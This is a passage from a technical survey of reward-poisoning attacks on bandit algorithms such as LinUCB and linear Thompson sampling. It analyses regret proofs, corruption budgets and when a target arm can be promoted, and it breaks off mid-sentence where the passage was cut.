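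To prove the lemma, note that each choice multiplies the determinant of $V_t$ by $1+w_t(x_t)^2$. The determinant starts at $\lambda^d$ and cannot exceed $(\lambda+T/d)^d$, so the logarithms of these factors sum to at most $d\log(1+T/(d\lambda))$. Each squared width is at most twice the corresponding logarithm, so the squared widths sum to at most twice this bound. For perpendicular arms, the lemma follows almost directly from the fact that $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$ grows like $\log n$. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) compares the lemma to a pigeonhole argument, since the learner can choose arms with large widths only so many times before it runs out of unexplored directions.

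By Cauchy–Schwarz again, the widths sum to at most $\sqrt{2dT\log(1+T/(d\lambda))}$. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019) shows that this step cannot avoid the logarithm even with one-dimensional features. Multiplying by $2\beta_T$, which is of order $\sqrt{d\log T}$, gives a regret bound of order $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors.

### The bias and the term it leaves behind

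Ridge regression is linear in the rewards, so the corrupted estimate splits into two parts:

$$\hat\theta_t=\hat\theta_t^{\,0}+b_t,\qquad b_t=V_t^{-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}c_s x_s .$$

Here $\hat\theta_t^{\,0}$ is the estimate that the same choices would have produced with honest rewards. The adversary influences those choices, but the confidence theorem holds for any way of choosing arms from past observations. The estimate $\hat\theta_t^{\,0}$ therefore still lies within $\beta_t$ of the true parameter, and all the damage is in the bias $b_t$. Its size is

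$$\|b_t\|_{V_t}=\Big\|\sum_{s=1}^{t-1} c_s x_s\Big\|_{V_t^{-1}}\le\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}|c_s|\,w_t(x_s)\le\frac{C}{\sqrt\lambda},$$

because no width can exceed $1/\sqrt\lambda$. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, give this bound to explain why OFUL's usual radius is too small under corruption.

Most of the proof survives. The elliptical potential lemma involves only feature vectors, so corrupted rewards cannot affect it, and LinUCB still picks the arm with the highest index. Optimism does not survive, because the best arm's index can now be lower than its true mean. If we repeat the argument with the original radius, we get

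$$r_t\le\left(2\beta_t+\frac{C}{\sqrt\lambda}\right)w_t(x_t)+\frac{C}{\sqrt\lambda}\,w_t(x_*).$$

The part with $w_t(x_t)$ adds only sublinear regret when $C$ is well below $\sqrt T$, because the lemma bounds the sum of the chosen arms' widths. The lemma may not bound the last term, which contains the width of the best arm, because LinUCB may not be choosing that arm. If the arms are perpendicular and LinUCB stops choosing the best arm after $N$ tries, that arm's width stays at $1/\sqrt{\lambda+N}$, and the sum of the last term over all rounds grows in proportion to $T$.

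To prove that regret is linear, we need an example such as the two-arm calculation, because a failed upper bound is not enough. In that example, UCB loses optimism before it abandons the better arm. Fourteen zero rewards push that arm's index below its true mean of 0.9, but it takes seventeen to push the index below the other arm's mean of 0.8.

We can learn more by keeping the bias itself in the inequality instead of its maximum size:

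$$r_t\le 2\beta_t w_t(x_t)+x_t^\top b_t-x_*^\top b_t .$$

The sum of $x_t^\top b_t$, which is positive when the chosen arm looks too good, is at most of order $C\sqrt{dT}$. The proof does not bound the sum of $-x_*^\top b_t$, which is positive when the best arm looks too bad. The two-arm example showed this same asymmetry between raising and lowering rewards. If the best arm is perpendicular to every other arm, only changes to its own rewards affect $x_*^\top b_t$. An adversary who never changes those rewards leaves this term at zero, and the proof still gives sub-linear regret if $C$ is well below $\sqrt T$. If the best arm isn't perpendicular to every other arm, $x_*^\top b_t$ can be negative even when the adversary never changes the best arm's rewards.

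### Restoring optimism when the budget is known

A learner that knows $C$ can add the largest possible bias to its radius and use $\beta_t+C/\sqrt\lambda$. The best arm's index then includes an extra $(C/\sqrt\lambda)\,w_t(x_*)$, which cancels the leftover term exactly. What remains is

$$r_t\le 2\left(\beta_t+\frac{C}{\sqrt\lambda}\right)w_t(x_t),$$

and the lemma applies again.

Ding and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind with a different bound on the bias. They add $\gamma_t C$ to the radius, where $\gamma_t^2$ is the sum of the squared widths of all arms chosen so far, and get regret of order $d(C+1)\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. Their proof also covers a learner that knows only an upper limit $C'$ on the budget. The leftover term is then $\gamma_t(C-C')\,w_t(x_*)$, which is zero or negative when $C'$ is at least $C$. Ordinary LinUCB is the case $C'=0$. If $C'$ is set too high,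 the guarantee still holds, but the regret bound grows with $C'$ even without corruption.

The factor $\gamma_t$, which grows like $\sqrt{d\log t}$, makes the radius larger than necessary, while the simpler bound $C/\sqrt\lambda$ does not grow with time. With constant $\lambda$, the simpler bound gives regret of order $d\sqrt T+C\sqrt{dT}$, which removes a factor of $\sqrt d$ from the term with $C$.

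If rewards are bounded, the learner can do better still. The matrix $V_t$ contains $x_sx_s^\top$ for every past choice, and a short calculation with its eigenvalues shows that

$$\|b_t\|_{V_t}\le\sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{t-1} c_s^2}\,.$$

If no single change exceeds 1, as with clicks, the right-hand side is at most $\sqrt C$. A radius of $\beta_t+\sqrt C$ is then enough, and regret is of order $d\sqrt T+\sqrt{dCT}$. This is sub-linear for almost any budget that grows more slowly than $T$, including budgets far above $\sqrt T$. He et al. list an algorithm with a similar guarantee, Robust OFUL (Wei et al., 2022), whose regret is of order $d\sqrt T+\sqrt{T\sum_s c_s^2}$.

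The table applies these radii, with $\lambda=1$, to the earlier example with means of 0.9 and 0.8, 50,000 rounds and a corruption of 15.3. The last two columns were calculated for this report, using expected values in place of averages, as before.

| Added to the radius | Regret bound, without logarithms | Regret, honest rewards | Regret, seventeen zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $d\sqrt T$, for honest rewards only | 82 | almost 5,000 |
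| $\sqrt C$ | $d\sqrt T+\sqrt{dCT}$, if no change exceeds 1 | about 290 | about 290 |
| $C/\sqrt\lambda$ | $d\sqrt T+C\sqrt{dT}$ | about 940 | about 940 |
| $\gamma_t C$ | $d(C+1)\sqrt T$ | about 2,000 | about 2,000 |

With any of the three larger radii, the attack has almost no effect, but the learner loses reward to extra exploration in every run. With the largest radius, it chooses the worse arm in about 40% of the 50,000 rounds, which is not much better than choosing at random. He et al. give less weight to rewards from arms with wide margins, which avoids multiplying $C$ by $\sqrt T$.

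### Where the logarithm comes from

The bounds on the bias also explain the critical budgets in the two-arm calculation. If LinUCB uses twice the usual radius, the proof still holds, with only a constant factor more regret, as long as the bias is at most $\beta_t$ in every round. If the adversary can change a single reward by any amount, a budget of up to $\beta_t\sqrt\lambda$ is harmless, which is of order $\sqrt{d\log T}$ when $\delta=1/T$. If no change exceeds 1, a budget of up to $\beta_t^2$ is harmless, which is of order $d\log T$. LinUCB abandoned the best arm at budgets of the same orders in the two-arm calculation, where the formula also contained $\beta^2$. This confirms that the logarithm in the critical budget comes from the radius, and the proof applies to any set of arms.

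LinUCB tolerates little bias because researchers have worked to make its confidence radius small. Its regret bound is proportional to $\beta_T$, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues present their smaller confidence sets as the main improvement over earlier work. They compare their radius with one that Dani, Hayes and Kakade published in 2008. For $d=2$, noise scale $\tfrac12$, $\lambda=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the older radius at round 50,000 is about 135, and the newer one is 3.8. The critical budget for bounded changes is proportional to the square of the radius, so the improvement reduced that budget by a factor of more than a thousand. The older radius was hardly a practical defence, because even with uncorrupted rewards it would have kept the learner exploring for far longer than 50,000 rounds.

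### Sub-linear below √T, or linear at log T?

Wang and colleagues say that LinUCB has sub-linear regret for any corruption of smaller order than $\sqrt T$. Ding and colleagues say that its regret becomes linear at a corruption budget of order $\log T$. Since $\log T$ is of smaller order than $\sqrt T$, the two statements cannot both be true of the same algorithm.

Wang and colleagues base their remark on a lemma that bounds the estimation error under attack by the usual radius plus $C/\sqrt\lambda$ and a term for changes to the target arm. The lemma is correct, but it covers only ridge regression, and a regret bound also requires optimism. They supply that step in the appendix, where their proof of the theorem about attacking LinUCB replaces the best arm's mean with its index and later replaces LinUCB's margin with the full estimation error times the width. Both replacements are valid only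 if LinUCB's margin already includes the corruption.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the radius accounts for corruption. Its preliminaries define the radius as a high-probability bound on the estimation error, which under attack would have to include $C/\sqrt\lambda$. But two lemmas about the size of the margins use the ordinary LinUCB radius with the noise scale set to 1, which has no corruption term.

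The remark is therefore true of LinUCB with an enlarged radius, which requires the learner to know $C$ or an upper bound on it well below $\sqrt T$, but false for LinUCB as people normally run it. The two-arm example is one counterexample, and the attack that Wang and colleagues describe for an adversary who knows $\theta$ gives another that does not rely on expected values. The adversary replaces the rewards of every arm except the target with rewards from a false parameter, under which the target is the best arm and keeps its true mean. LinUCB then observes the same rewards as in an uncorrupted problem with the false parameter. By the guarantee for a fixed gap, it chooses the other arms at most on the order of $d^2\log^2T$ times, and each of those rounds adds a bounded amount of corruption on average. The total corruption is therefore polylogarithmic in $T$, while the regret is linear if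 the target is truly suboptimal. A suitable false parameter does not exist for every set of arms, but it always exists when the arms are orthogonal.

Ding and colleagues' statement holds for LinUCB with the ordinary radius, at least on problems like the two-arm one, but their theorem shows that it fails once the radius includes the budget. The gap in the appendix also affects Wang and colleagues' theorem about attacking LinUCB without knowing $\theta$. As written, its proof applies to a learner whose radius already accounts for the attack, and an attacker would not normally face such a learner.

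### The same step for Thompson sampling

LinTS adds no margin to its estimates, so it cannot be optimistic in every round. Its regret proof only requires that, with at least some probability $p$, the sampled parameter is optimistic, meaning that the best arm's sampled value is at least its true mean. The chosen arm's sampled value is then at least as high, so the learner's uncertainty about that arm limits the loss, just as for LinUCB. LinTS may lose more between optimistic rounds, but these are about $1/p$ rounds apart on average, and the regret bound grows by roughly that factor.

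With honest rewards, the best arm's estimate is too low by at most $\beta_t w_t(x_*)$, and the standard deviation of its sampled value is $v\,w_t(x_*)$. The width cancels, which gives

$$p\ge\Pr\!\left(Z\ge\frac{\beta_t}{v}\right),$$

where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian. If $v$ is at least $\beta_t$, this probability is at least 0.16 however long the horizon. This is why Agrawal and Goyal inflate the variance. *Geometry-Aware Bandit Algorithms* reports that later work by Hamidi and Bayati confirmed that such inflation is necessary for a guarantee of this kind.

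Corruption shifts the centre of the Gaussian, and the same argument then gives only

$$p\ge\Pr\!\left(Z\ge\frac{\beta_t+\|b_t\|_{V_t}}{v}\right).$$

If the bias equals $v$, the guaranteed probability $p$ of an optimistic draw falls from 0.16 to 0.023. If the bias is $4v$, $p$ is about 3 in 10 million, and the factor $1/p$ makes the regret bound useless for any ordinary horizon. The LinTS proof thus breaks at the same step as the LinUCB proof, but gradually, because a lower estimate makes optimistic draws rarer without ruling them out.

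Because LinTS fails gradually, we can estimate how much corruption it tolerates. This estimate is an original sketch, not a published theorem. If no change exceeds 1, the bias is at most $\sqrt C$, so a budget of $C=v^2$ increases the regret bound by only a constant factor. A budget of $\kappa v^2\log T$ makes $1/p$ about $T^{\kappa/2}$, so the regret is at most of order $T^{(1+\kappa)/2}$, which is sub-linear for any $\kappa$ below 1. With Agrawal and Goyal's variance, $v^2$ is of order $d\log T$, so LinTS can tolerate corruption of order $d\log^2T$ with a small enough constant. This agrees with the two-arm calculation and extends it to other sets of arms. In the 50,000-round example, $v$ is about 8.3, and seventeen rewards set to zero reduce the guaranteed chance of an optimistic draw only from 0.32 to 0.18.

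With a constant $v$, which many practitioners use, the proof fails even for uncorrupted rewards because $\beta_t/v$ grows with the horizon. Raising $v$ to at least $\beta_t+\sqrt C$, which requires knowing the corruption budget $C$, brings the probability back to 0.16. But, as with LinUCB's larger radius, this makes LinTS explore more in every run, even without an attack.

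## What the attack theorems prove, and for which algorithms

Most attack theorems address how much corruption an adversary needs to make the algorithm favor a target arm, which causes linear regret if that arm is suboptimal. The corruption needed ranges from order $\sqrt{\log T}$ to order $\sqrt T$ or more, depending on the algorithm and on what the adversary may do.

### Turning one honest problem into another

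Jun and colleagues first consider an adversary who knows every arm's true mean. Whenever the learner chooses an arm other than the target, the adversary subtracts just enough from the reward to put that arm's mean slightly below the target's. As in the false-parameter attack, the learner then faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best arm. If the learner's regret without corruption is of order $\log T$, the total corruption is also of order $\log T$.

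An adversary who does not know the means could subtract a constant $A$ instead, but this works only if $A$ exceeds the largest gap between the target and a better arm. In the main theorems of Jun and colleagues, the adversary does not have to guess $A$. It tracks the target's average reward, which it never alters, and lowers every other arm's average to a safe distance below it. That distance includes twice the margin of error of the target's average, because the average may now be above the true mean by up to one margin and later fall below it by up to another.

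Against UCB the adversary adds the further distance $\Delta_0$ mentioned in the two-arm calculation. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the corruption spent on an arm whose mean exceeds the target's by $\Delta_i$ is then at most about

$$\frac{9\sigma^2(\Delta_i+\Delta_0)}{\Delta_0^2}\,\log T .$$

With $\Delta_0=\sigma$ this is of order $(\Delta_i+\sigma)\log T$.

The other algorithm Jun and colleagues attack is ε-greedy, which usually picks the arm with the highest average reward but with a small probability picks an arm at random. If that probability is $cK/t$ in round $t$, each arm gets about $c\log T$ random tries that no adversary can prevent. The adversary can only make the learner choose the target in the remaining rounds, which takes total corruption of order $\log T\sum_i\Delta_i$.

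### How far the cost can fall

When the adversary may change a reward by any amount, the attack by Zuo described earlier reduces the corruption needed against UCB to about $\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$ per arm. The later version of the paper adds a similar attack on Thompson sampling for unrelated arms, where the algorithm draws each arm's value from a Gaussian with variance $1/N$. The leading term in the corruption needed is $\sqrt{\log T}$ per arm, without the factor $\sigma$, because the spread of the draws does not depend on the reward noise.

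Zuo's lower bounds show that an adversary cannot succeed with a much smaller budget. With two arms and a budget below $\Delta+0.22\,\sigma\sqrt{\log T}-1$, UCB chooses the better arm more than $T/26$ times with probability 0.9. For ε-greedy, the threshold is of order $\Delta\log T$, no matter how much the adversary can change a single reward. Random exploration keeps producing uncorrupted rewards, and the adversary has to outweigh about $c\log T$ of them.

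These lower bounds are on the corruption needed to promote the target, but regret can be linear without that. For example, a learner that chooses the better arm in $T/26$ rounds can still choose the worse one in all the others. For UCB, a small extension of Zuo's argument covers linear regret too. If UCB chooses the worse arm in a fixed share of the rounds, there are two cases at the last such round. If the better arm has been tried less than 1/25 as often as the worse one, Zuo's inequality applies and the corruption is at least of order $\sqrt{\log T}$. Otherwise, both arms have been tried a number of times proportional to $T$, and only corruption proportional to $T$ could make the worse arm look better.

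### Attacks that do not depend on the algorithm

Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, drop the assumption that the adversary knows which algorithm it faces. They state that their online attack makes any bandit algorithm incur linear regret, with a total change to the rewards that grows logarithmically in the number of rounds. Like Jun and colleagues, they measure this total by summing the absolute changes, and they consider unrelated arms and a strong adversary who does not know the arms' mean rewards.

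The word "any" needs a qualification. A learner whose clean regret is of order $\sqrt T$ may try inferior arms about $\sqrt T$ times, and the adversary has to corrupt the reward each time. Liu and Lai describe the attack more narrowly, as effective against algorithms with logarithmic regret.

Garcelon and colleagues also object that the altered rewards in this attack drift, whereas a standard regret guarantee assumes that each arm's mean stays fixed. The drift arises because the adversary decides how much to subtract using its own confidence bounds on the arms' true means, and these bounds tighten over time. A learner could, for example, test for drift and choose arms at random once it detected any. Its clean regret could still be sub-linear, but it would not settle on the target arm, and the adversary would have to keep altering rewards in a fixed share of the rounds. UCB and similar rules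 do not test for drift, so the objection makes the result less general but leaves the usual algorithms vulnerable.

Liu and Shroff also study offline attacks, in which the adversary edits a stored batch of rewards before the learner updates. They measure the size of an edit by the sum of squared changes to the rewards. For ε-greedy and UCB, they show that the smallest successful edit can be found by solving a quadratic program. For Gaussian Thompson sampling, they replace the exact condition for success with a simpler sufficient one. These results guarantee only the learner's next choice, or its probability, and do not bound regret over a run.

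### What Garcelon and colleagues prove about LinUCB

Garcelon and colleagues propose an attack that doesn't make rewards drift over time. In their model, visitors' features arrive at random, and every mean reward is positive and at most 1. The adversary sees the chosen arm and, unless it is the target, replaces the reward with fresh mean-zero noise. The learner therefore faces an ordinary stationary bandit problem in which the target is the best arm for every visitor.

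If the learner's regret on that problem is at most $f(T)$, and the target's mean reward is at least $\mu_{\min}>0$ for every visitor, the learner can choose other arms at most $f(T)/\mu_{\min}$ times. The adversary uses a bounded amount of corruption, on average, in each of those rounds. A strong adversary can therefore mislead any learner with sub-linear clean regret by using a sub-linear amount of corruption. This argument does not prove that a logarithmic amount is enough, although the abstract gives a bound of $O(\log T)$ and the introduction extends it to any bandit algorithm. The paper's appendix gives total corruption of order $\sqrt T$ for EXP4, an algorithm that combines the advice of several experts.

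For LinUCB the paper states that, with high probability, the number of rounds spent on other arms is at most

$$\frac{64K\sigma^2\lambda S^2}{\Delta^2}\left(d\log\frac{\lambda+TL^2/d}{\delta^2}\right)^2,$$

where $S$ and $L$ limit the lengths of the parameters and of the feature vectors. The logarithm is squared. The Δ here is also not the gap between the best arm and the target. The paper defines it by comparing arms within a set of targets, and with a single target it has to be read as $\mu_{\min}$.

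The paper refers to an appendix for the derivation, but that appendix contains only pseudocode. The printed constant cannot be right in general, because it goes to zero with λ, while LinUCB with a tiny λ still tries every arm. The order in $d$ and $T$ is correct, though, and follows from the regret proof in the previous section. When LinUCB chooses another arm, that arm's index is at least $\mu_{\min}$ although its apparent mean is zero, so $\mu_{\min}\le 2\beta_t w_t(x_t)$. Squaring this and summing over the $N_j$ rounds in which LinUCB chooses arm $j$ gives, for feature vectors of length at most 1 and $\lambda\ge1$,

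$$N_j\,\mu_{\min}^2\le 4\beta_T^2\sum w_t(x_t)^2\le 8d\,\beta_T^2\log\!\left(1+\frac{T}{d\lambda}\right).$$

One factor of the squared logarithm comes from $\beta_T^2$ and the other from the elliptical potential lemma, which is needed only because features can differ between visitors. If every visitor has the same features, the width after $n$ tries is about $1/\sqrt n$, so $N_j$ is at most about $4\beta_T^2/\mu_{\min}^2$, which contains only one logarithm.

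Garcelon and colleagues write that another attack, designed only for LinUCB with unbounded rewards, can be proved to need $O(\log T)$ total corruption, but they give no proof. In this attack, the adversary subtracts from the reward the difference between the chosen arm's upper confidence bound and the target arm's lower confidence bound. The same paper has a bound with a cubed logarithm, but it is for an attack that alters feature vectors, not rewards.

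### An adversary who never sees the choices

All the online attacks above need a strong adversary. Xu and colleagues show that a weak one is enough against a broad class of algorithms, which they call mean-based. In each round, a mean-based algorithm chooses an arm with probabilities that depend only on the arms' average rewards and how many times each has been tried. A higher average must never make an arm less likely to be chosen, and more tries must never make an arm more likely to be chosen if its average is below the highest. Xu and colleagues place UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling in this class.

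Their theorem states that every mean-based algorithm with sub-linear clean regret has linear regret on some problem after $o(T)$ corrupted rounds. The proof compares three problems, each with two arms:

- **The attacked problem.** The target has mean μ and the other arm is better. The adversary first makes both arms pay 0, then makes the target pay 1 and the better arm 0, and then stops.
- **The look-alike problem.** The target really does pay 1 and the other arm 0, and the adversary only sets the rewards of the initial phase to 0. Until the adversary stops in the attacked problem, the learner sees the same rewards in both. If it does well here, it must soon settle on the target there.
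- **The honest problem.** The arms pay $\mu/4$ and $\mu/2$, and nobody alters anything. A learner with sub-linear regret rarely chooses the arm that pays $\mu/4$.

After the attack, the better arm's average reward stays below $\mu/4$ for a long time, while the target arm's stays above $\mu/2$. The learner should therefore choose the better arm even less often than it chooses the worse arm in the honest problem. A learner that does well on both the look-alike and honest problems must therefore have linear regret on the attacked problem.

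The last comparison has a gap. The target has had more tries in the attacked problem than in the honest one, and the definition does not limit how extra tries of the leading arm affect the choice. In UCB, extra tries shrink the leading arm's margin, which makes the other arm slightly more attractive. The general theorem therefore needs one more condition or a different argument. Xu and colleagues also prove separate results for the three named algorithms, and those proofs do not use this step.

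Against UCB, the attack takes on the order of $K\log T/\mu^2$ corrupted rounds, after which the learner chooses the target in every round with probability at least $1-1/T$. The bound depends on the target's mean $\mu$ instead of the gap because the attack makes the other arms appear to have mean reward zero, so the apparent gap is $\mu$. The order notation omits a factor of $1/(1-\mu)$, because the target's average has to rise from zero back to $\mu$, which takes many rounds if $\mu$ is close to 1. An adversary that does not know $\mu$ can estimate it from the true rewards while corrupting the initial phase, without changing the order of the number of corrupted rounds.

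For Thompson sampling with clicks, Xu and colleagues analyse the version that draws each arm's click rate from a Beta distribution. For a fixed number of arms, the attack again corrupts on the order of $\log T/\mu^2$ rounds, although the proof's bound grows exponentially with the number of arms. In the earlier example, this version is more fragile than the Gaussian one. After $n$ zeros and no clicks, the probability that the better arm's draw exceeds 0.8 is $0.2^{\,n+1}$, so six zeros reduce it to 1 in 78,000. With Gaussian draws and $v=1$, a similar reduction took about 27 zeros. Over a long run of zeros, the Beta distribution's width shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, while the Gaussian's shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

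Xu and colleagues say that EXP3, an algorithm designed for rewards that an opponent chooses, is robust in their setting. Garcelon and colleagues say that attacks like theirs could work against it. Both statements can be true, because the adversaries differ in how often they must corrupt rewards. To make every arm except the target look worthless for the whole run, a weak adversary has to corrupt rewards in every round. A strong one does so only when EXP3 chooses a non-target arm, which happens in about $\sqrt T$ rounds.

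The table lists the online results. The last column gives the number of rounds in which the learner does not choose the target.

| Work and algorithm | Adversary | Corruption needed | Rounds on other arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues, any algorithm with logarithmic regret | strong, knows the means | order $\log T$, total change | order $\log T$ |
| Jun and colleagues, ε-greedy with rate $cK/t$ | strong | order $\log T$, total change | order $\log T$ |
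| Jun and colleagues, UCB | strong | order $\log T$, total change | order $\log T$ |
| Zuo, UCB and Gaussian Thompson sampling | strong, changes of any size | about $\sqrt{\log T}$, total change | order $\log\log T$ |
| Liu and Shroff, stated for any algorithm | strong | order $\log T$, total change | sub-linear |
| Garcelon and colleagues, any algorithm with sub-linear regret | strong | sub-linear, total change | sub-linear |
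| Garcelon and colleagues, LinUCB with separate parameters | strong | order $\log^2T$, total change | order $\log^2T$ |
| Xu and colleagues, UCB and Beta Thompson sampling | weak | order $\log T$, corrupted rounds | order $\log T$ |
| Xu and colleagues, ε-greedy with constant rate ε | weak | about $\varepsilon T/\mu$, corrupted rounds | about $\varepsilon T/\mu$ |

### Where the claim about shared-parameter LinUCB comes from

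None of these theorems covers LinUCB with a shared parameter and arms that resemble each other. With a fixed set of arms, LinUCB and LinTS meet the main requirement of the mean-based class, because the ridge estimate depends only on each arm's average reward and number of pulls, but they can violate the class's condition on averages. If arm $b$ has twice the feature vector of arm $a$, a higher average for $a$ raises the estimate for $b$ twice as much as the estimate for $a$, which can make the learner switch from $a$ to $b$.

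The claim seems to have entered the literature on linear bandits through Li, Lou and Shan's *Stochastic Linear Optimization with Adversarial Corruption* (2019). In one sentence on related work, they say that OFUL and an older algorithm, ConfidenceBall, suffer linear regret even under small corruption, "similar to the result of Lykouris et al." They give no proof, and the result they cite concerns unrelated arms. Two years later, Ding and colleagues relied instead on Garcelon and colleagues, whose explicit bound has a squared logarithm.

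For perpendicular arms the claim has a short direct proof, which does not come from any of these papers. Suppose that the feature vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the adversary sets every reward to zero unless it comes from the target, whose mean is $\mu>0$. LinUCB's estimate for any other arm is then exactly zero, and after $n$ tries that arm's index is $\beta_t/\sqrt{\lambda+n}$. The learner sees the same rewards as in an honest problem where the other arms never pay. The confidence theorem therefore applies, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the target's index never falls below μ. LinUCB can choose another arm only while that arm's index is at least μ, which limits its number of tries to

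$$\frac{\beta_T^2}{\mu^2}+1-\lambda .$$

The total corruption is at most $K-1$ times this number. If δ is fixed or equals $1/T$, this total is logarithmic in $T$, while LinUCB loses at least Δ in almost every round. With the LinUCB radius from the earlier example, the bound is 22.3, which allows at most 22 zeros. The calculation with expected values gave the same number.

The proof also covers a problem of the kind that Li, Lou and Shan consider, in which the learner may choose any point of a polytope. One example is the polytope whose corners are the origin and $d$ perpendicular vectors of length 1. The index is a convex function of the features, so LinUCB can always maximize it at a corner, and it never chooses the origin, whose index is zero. The assertion about OFUL and the order $\log T$ are therefore correct for at least some problems. The assertion does not extend to every arm set,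 because in some sets no small corruption can promote a given target.

### What is proved for linear Thompson sampling

The general theorem of Garcelon and colleagues covers LinTS if the algorithm's sampling variance is large enough for Agrawal and Goyal's regret bound to hold. Since that bound is of order $\sqrt T$, the theorem guarantees linear regret only for corruption of about the same order. None of the papers above gives a smaller figure specifically for LinTS. Garcelon and colleagues also analyse an attack on LinTS in detail, but in that attack the adversary alters one visitor's features instead of the rewards.

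When the arms are orthogonal, $v=1$ and λ is negligible, LinTS is the same algorithm as the Gaussian Thompson sampling that Zuo attacks. If rewards are unbounded, Zuo's attack therefore also works on LinTS with total corruption of about $\sqrt{\log T}$.

For the larger variance that the regret bound requires, a sketch similar to the LinUCB proof gives a better figure than $\sqrt T$. The adversary again sets all rewards to zero except the target's. With high probability, every draw in the run stays within a few times $\sqrt{\log T}$ standard deviations of its mean. Once another arm has been chosen on the order of $v^2\log T/\mu^2$ times, its draws therefore stay below $\mu/2$, and it can be chosen again only if the target's draw is also below $\mu/2$. In every round, the target's draw is at least $\mu$ with probability 0.16 or more. On average, these later choices of other arms are therefore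 at most about five times as frequent as choices of the target, and they stop once the target has also been chosen enough times.

The learner thus chooses the other arms on the order of $Kv^2\log T/\mu^2$ times in total. With Agrawal and Goyal's variance, this count is of order $Kd\log^2T/\mu^2$, and the corruption is of the same order. The earlier sketch based on optimistic draws gave a lower bound of the same order in $T$, so the critical budget for a fixed number of perpendicular arms is of order $\log^2T$.

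## How the shape of the arm set limits the damage

In the two-arm example, LinUCB can choose the worse arm forever without learning anything about the better one, because their feature vectors are perpendicular. Suppose instead that the worse arm has features $x$ and mean $\mu>0$, and the better arm has features $2x$. Both means are linear in the same parameter, so the better arm's mean is $2\mu$, and every uncorrupted reward from the worse arm is also evidence about the better arm's mean.

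LinUCB's estimate for the better arm is always twice its estimate for the worse one, and the same is true of the margins. The better arm therefore has the higher index whenever the worse arm's index is positive. If the rewards are clicks, the estimates cannot fall below zero, so LinUCB never chooses the worse arm, however large the corruption budget. An adversary who can report negative rewards has to outweigh all the honest ones. By the confidence theorem, the worse arm's index in round $t$ is at least $\mu-2C/(t-1)$, so LinUCB can choose that arm only in about the first $2C/\mu$ rounds, for a total loss of about $2C$. Linear regret would take corruption proportional to $T$. (This calculation is original.)

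Most arm sets lie between these two extremes. Uncorrupted rewards from one arm determine $\theta$ only along that arm's feature vector. The adversary may still be able to mislead the learner about $\theta$ in the perpendicular directions.

### When a false parameter exists

Wang and colleagues worked out exactly when this freedom is enough to promote a given target arm. They call a problem attackable for that target if, against any learner with sub-linear clean regret, a strong adversary with a sub-linear budget can make the learner choose the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Write $x_\dagger$ for the target's features and $\tilde\theta$ for a false parameter. The test is a small optimisation problem:

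$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\epsilon,\,\tilde\theta}\quad &\epsilon\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_\dagger^\top\tilde\theta\ \ge\ \epsilon+x^\top\tilde\theta\quad\text{for every other arm } x,\\
& x_\dagger^\top\tilde\theta\ =\ x_\dagger^\top\theta,\\
& \|\tilde\theta\|\le 1 .
\end{aligned}$$

The problem is attackable if and only if the largest possible $\epsilon$ is positive.

The inequality for the other arms makes the target the best arm under the false parameter, by a margin of at least $\epsilon$. The equality keeps the target's mean at its true value. The adversary needs this because a successful attack makes the learner choose the target almost every time, so changing its mean by even a small fixed amount would require total corruption proportional to $T$. The limit on the length of $\tilde\theta$ keeps the false rewards on the same scale as the real ones.

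If a suitable $\tilde\theta$ exists, the adversary can use it in the false-parameter attack described earlier, which needs only polylogarithmic corruption against LinUCB.

The proof of the converse uses LinUCB's estimate $\hat\theta_t$. If LinUCB chooses the target almost all the time and the adversary's budget is sub-linear, uncorrupted rewards dominate the target's average, so LinUCB's estimate of the target's mean approaches the truth. But LinUCB keeps choosing the target only if $\hat\theta_t$ also makes the target look best. In the long run, $\hat\theta_t$ would then be the kind of false parameter that the test checks for. If no such parameter exists, the attack must fail.

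The length limit somewhat weakens this half of the theorem. Wang and colleagues choose the penalty $\lambda$ to keep the estimate $\hat\theta_t$ shorter than 1. LinUCB with an ordinary fixed penalty has no such limit, so an adversary who can report extreme rewards might succeed with a longer false parameter. The limit also affects their corollary that every target is attackable when the arms are orthogonal. The proof lowers the other arms' means as far as necessary without checking the length of the resulting parameter. This can cause a problem only if the target's mean is negative.

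### An arm the adversary cannot promote

Wang and colleagues give an example with three arms, whose features are $(0,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(-1,2)$. The true parameter is $(1,1)$, so the second arm is best. These vectors are longer than 1, but dividing them all by 10 changes nothing important. The table shows the arms' means under the true parameter and two false ones.

| Arm | Features | True mean | Mean under $(0,1)$ | Mean under $(-0.2,\,0.4)$ |
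|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $(0,1)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second | $(1,2)$ | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Third | $(-1,2)$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the adversary wants to promote the first arm. A false parameter that keeps this arm's mean at 1 must have the form $(\alpha,1)$, which gives the other two arms means of $2+\alpha$ and $2-\alpha$. The adversary's best choice is $\alpha=0$, but the first arm's mean is then still 1 below the other two. If the adversary lowers the second arm's rewards, LinUCB's estimate of $\alpha$ falls and its estimate of the third arm's mean rises.

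The reason is that the average of the second and third feature vectors is $(0,2)$, twice the first arm's vector, so under any parameter the average of their means is twice the first arm's mean. More generally, the adversary cannot promote a target with a positive mean if some weighted average of the other arms' features equals $c\,x_\dagger$ with $c\ge1$. The simplest case is a target $x$ and another arm $2x$. If no weighted average has this form, a false parameter exists by a standard theorem on linear inequalities, although its norm may exceed 1.

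This geometric condition also leads to a more precise bound for LinUCB, which is original. The margin of a weighted average of arms is never larger than the weighted average of their margins. If $c>1$, some other arm therefore has a higher index than the target whenever the target's index is positive. If no single change exceeds 1, the earlier bound of $\sqrt C$ on the bias implies that after $n$ tries the target's index is at least $\mu-\sqrt{C/n}$, where $\mu$ is its true mean. With probability at least $1-\delta$, LinUCB thus chooses the target at most

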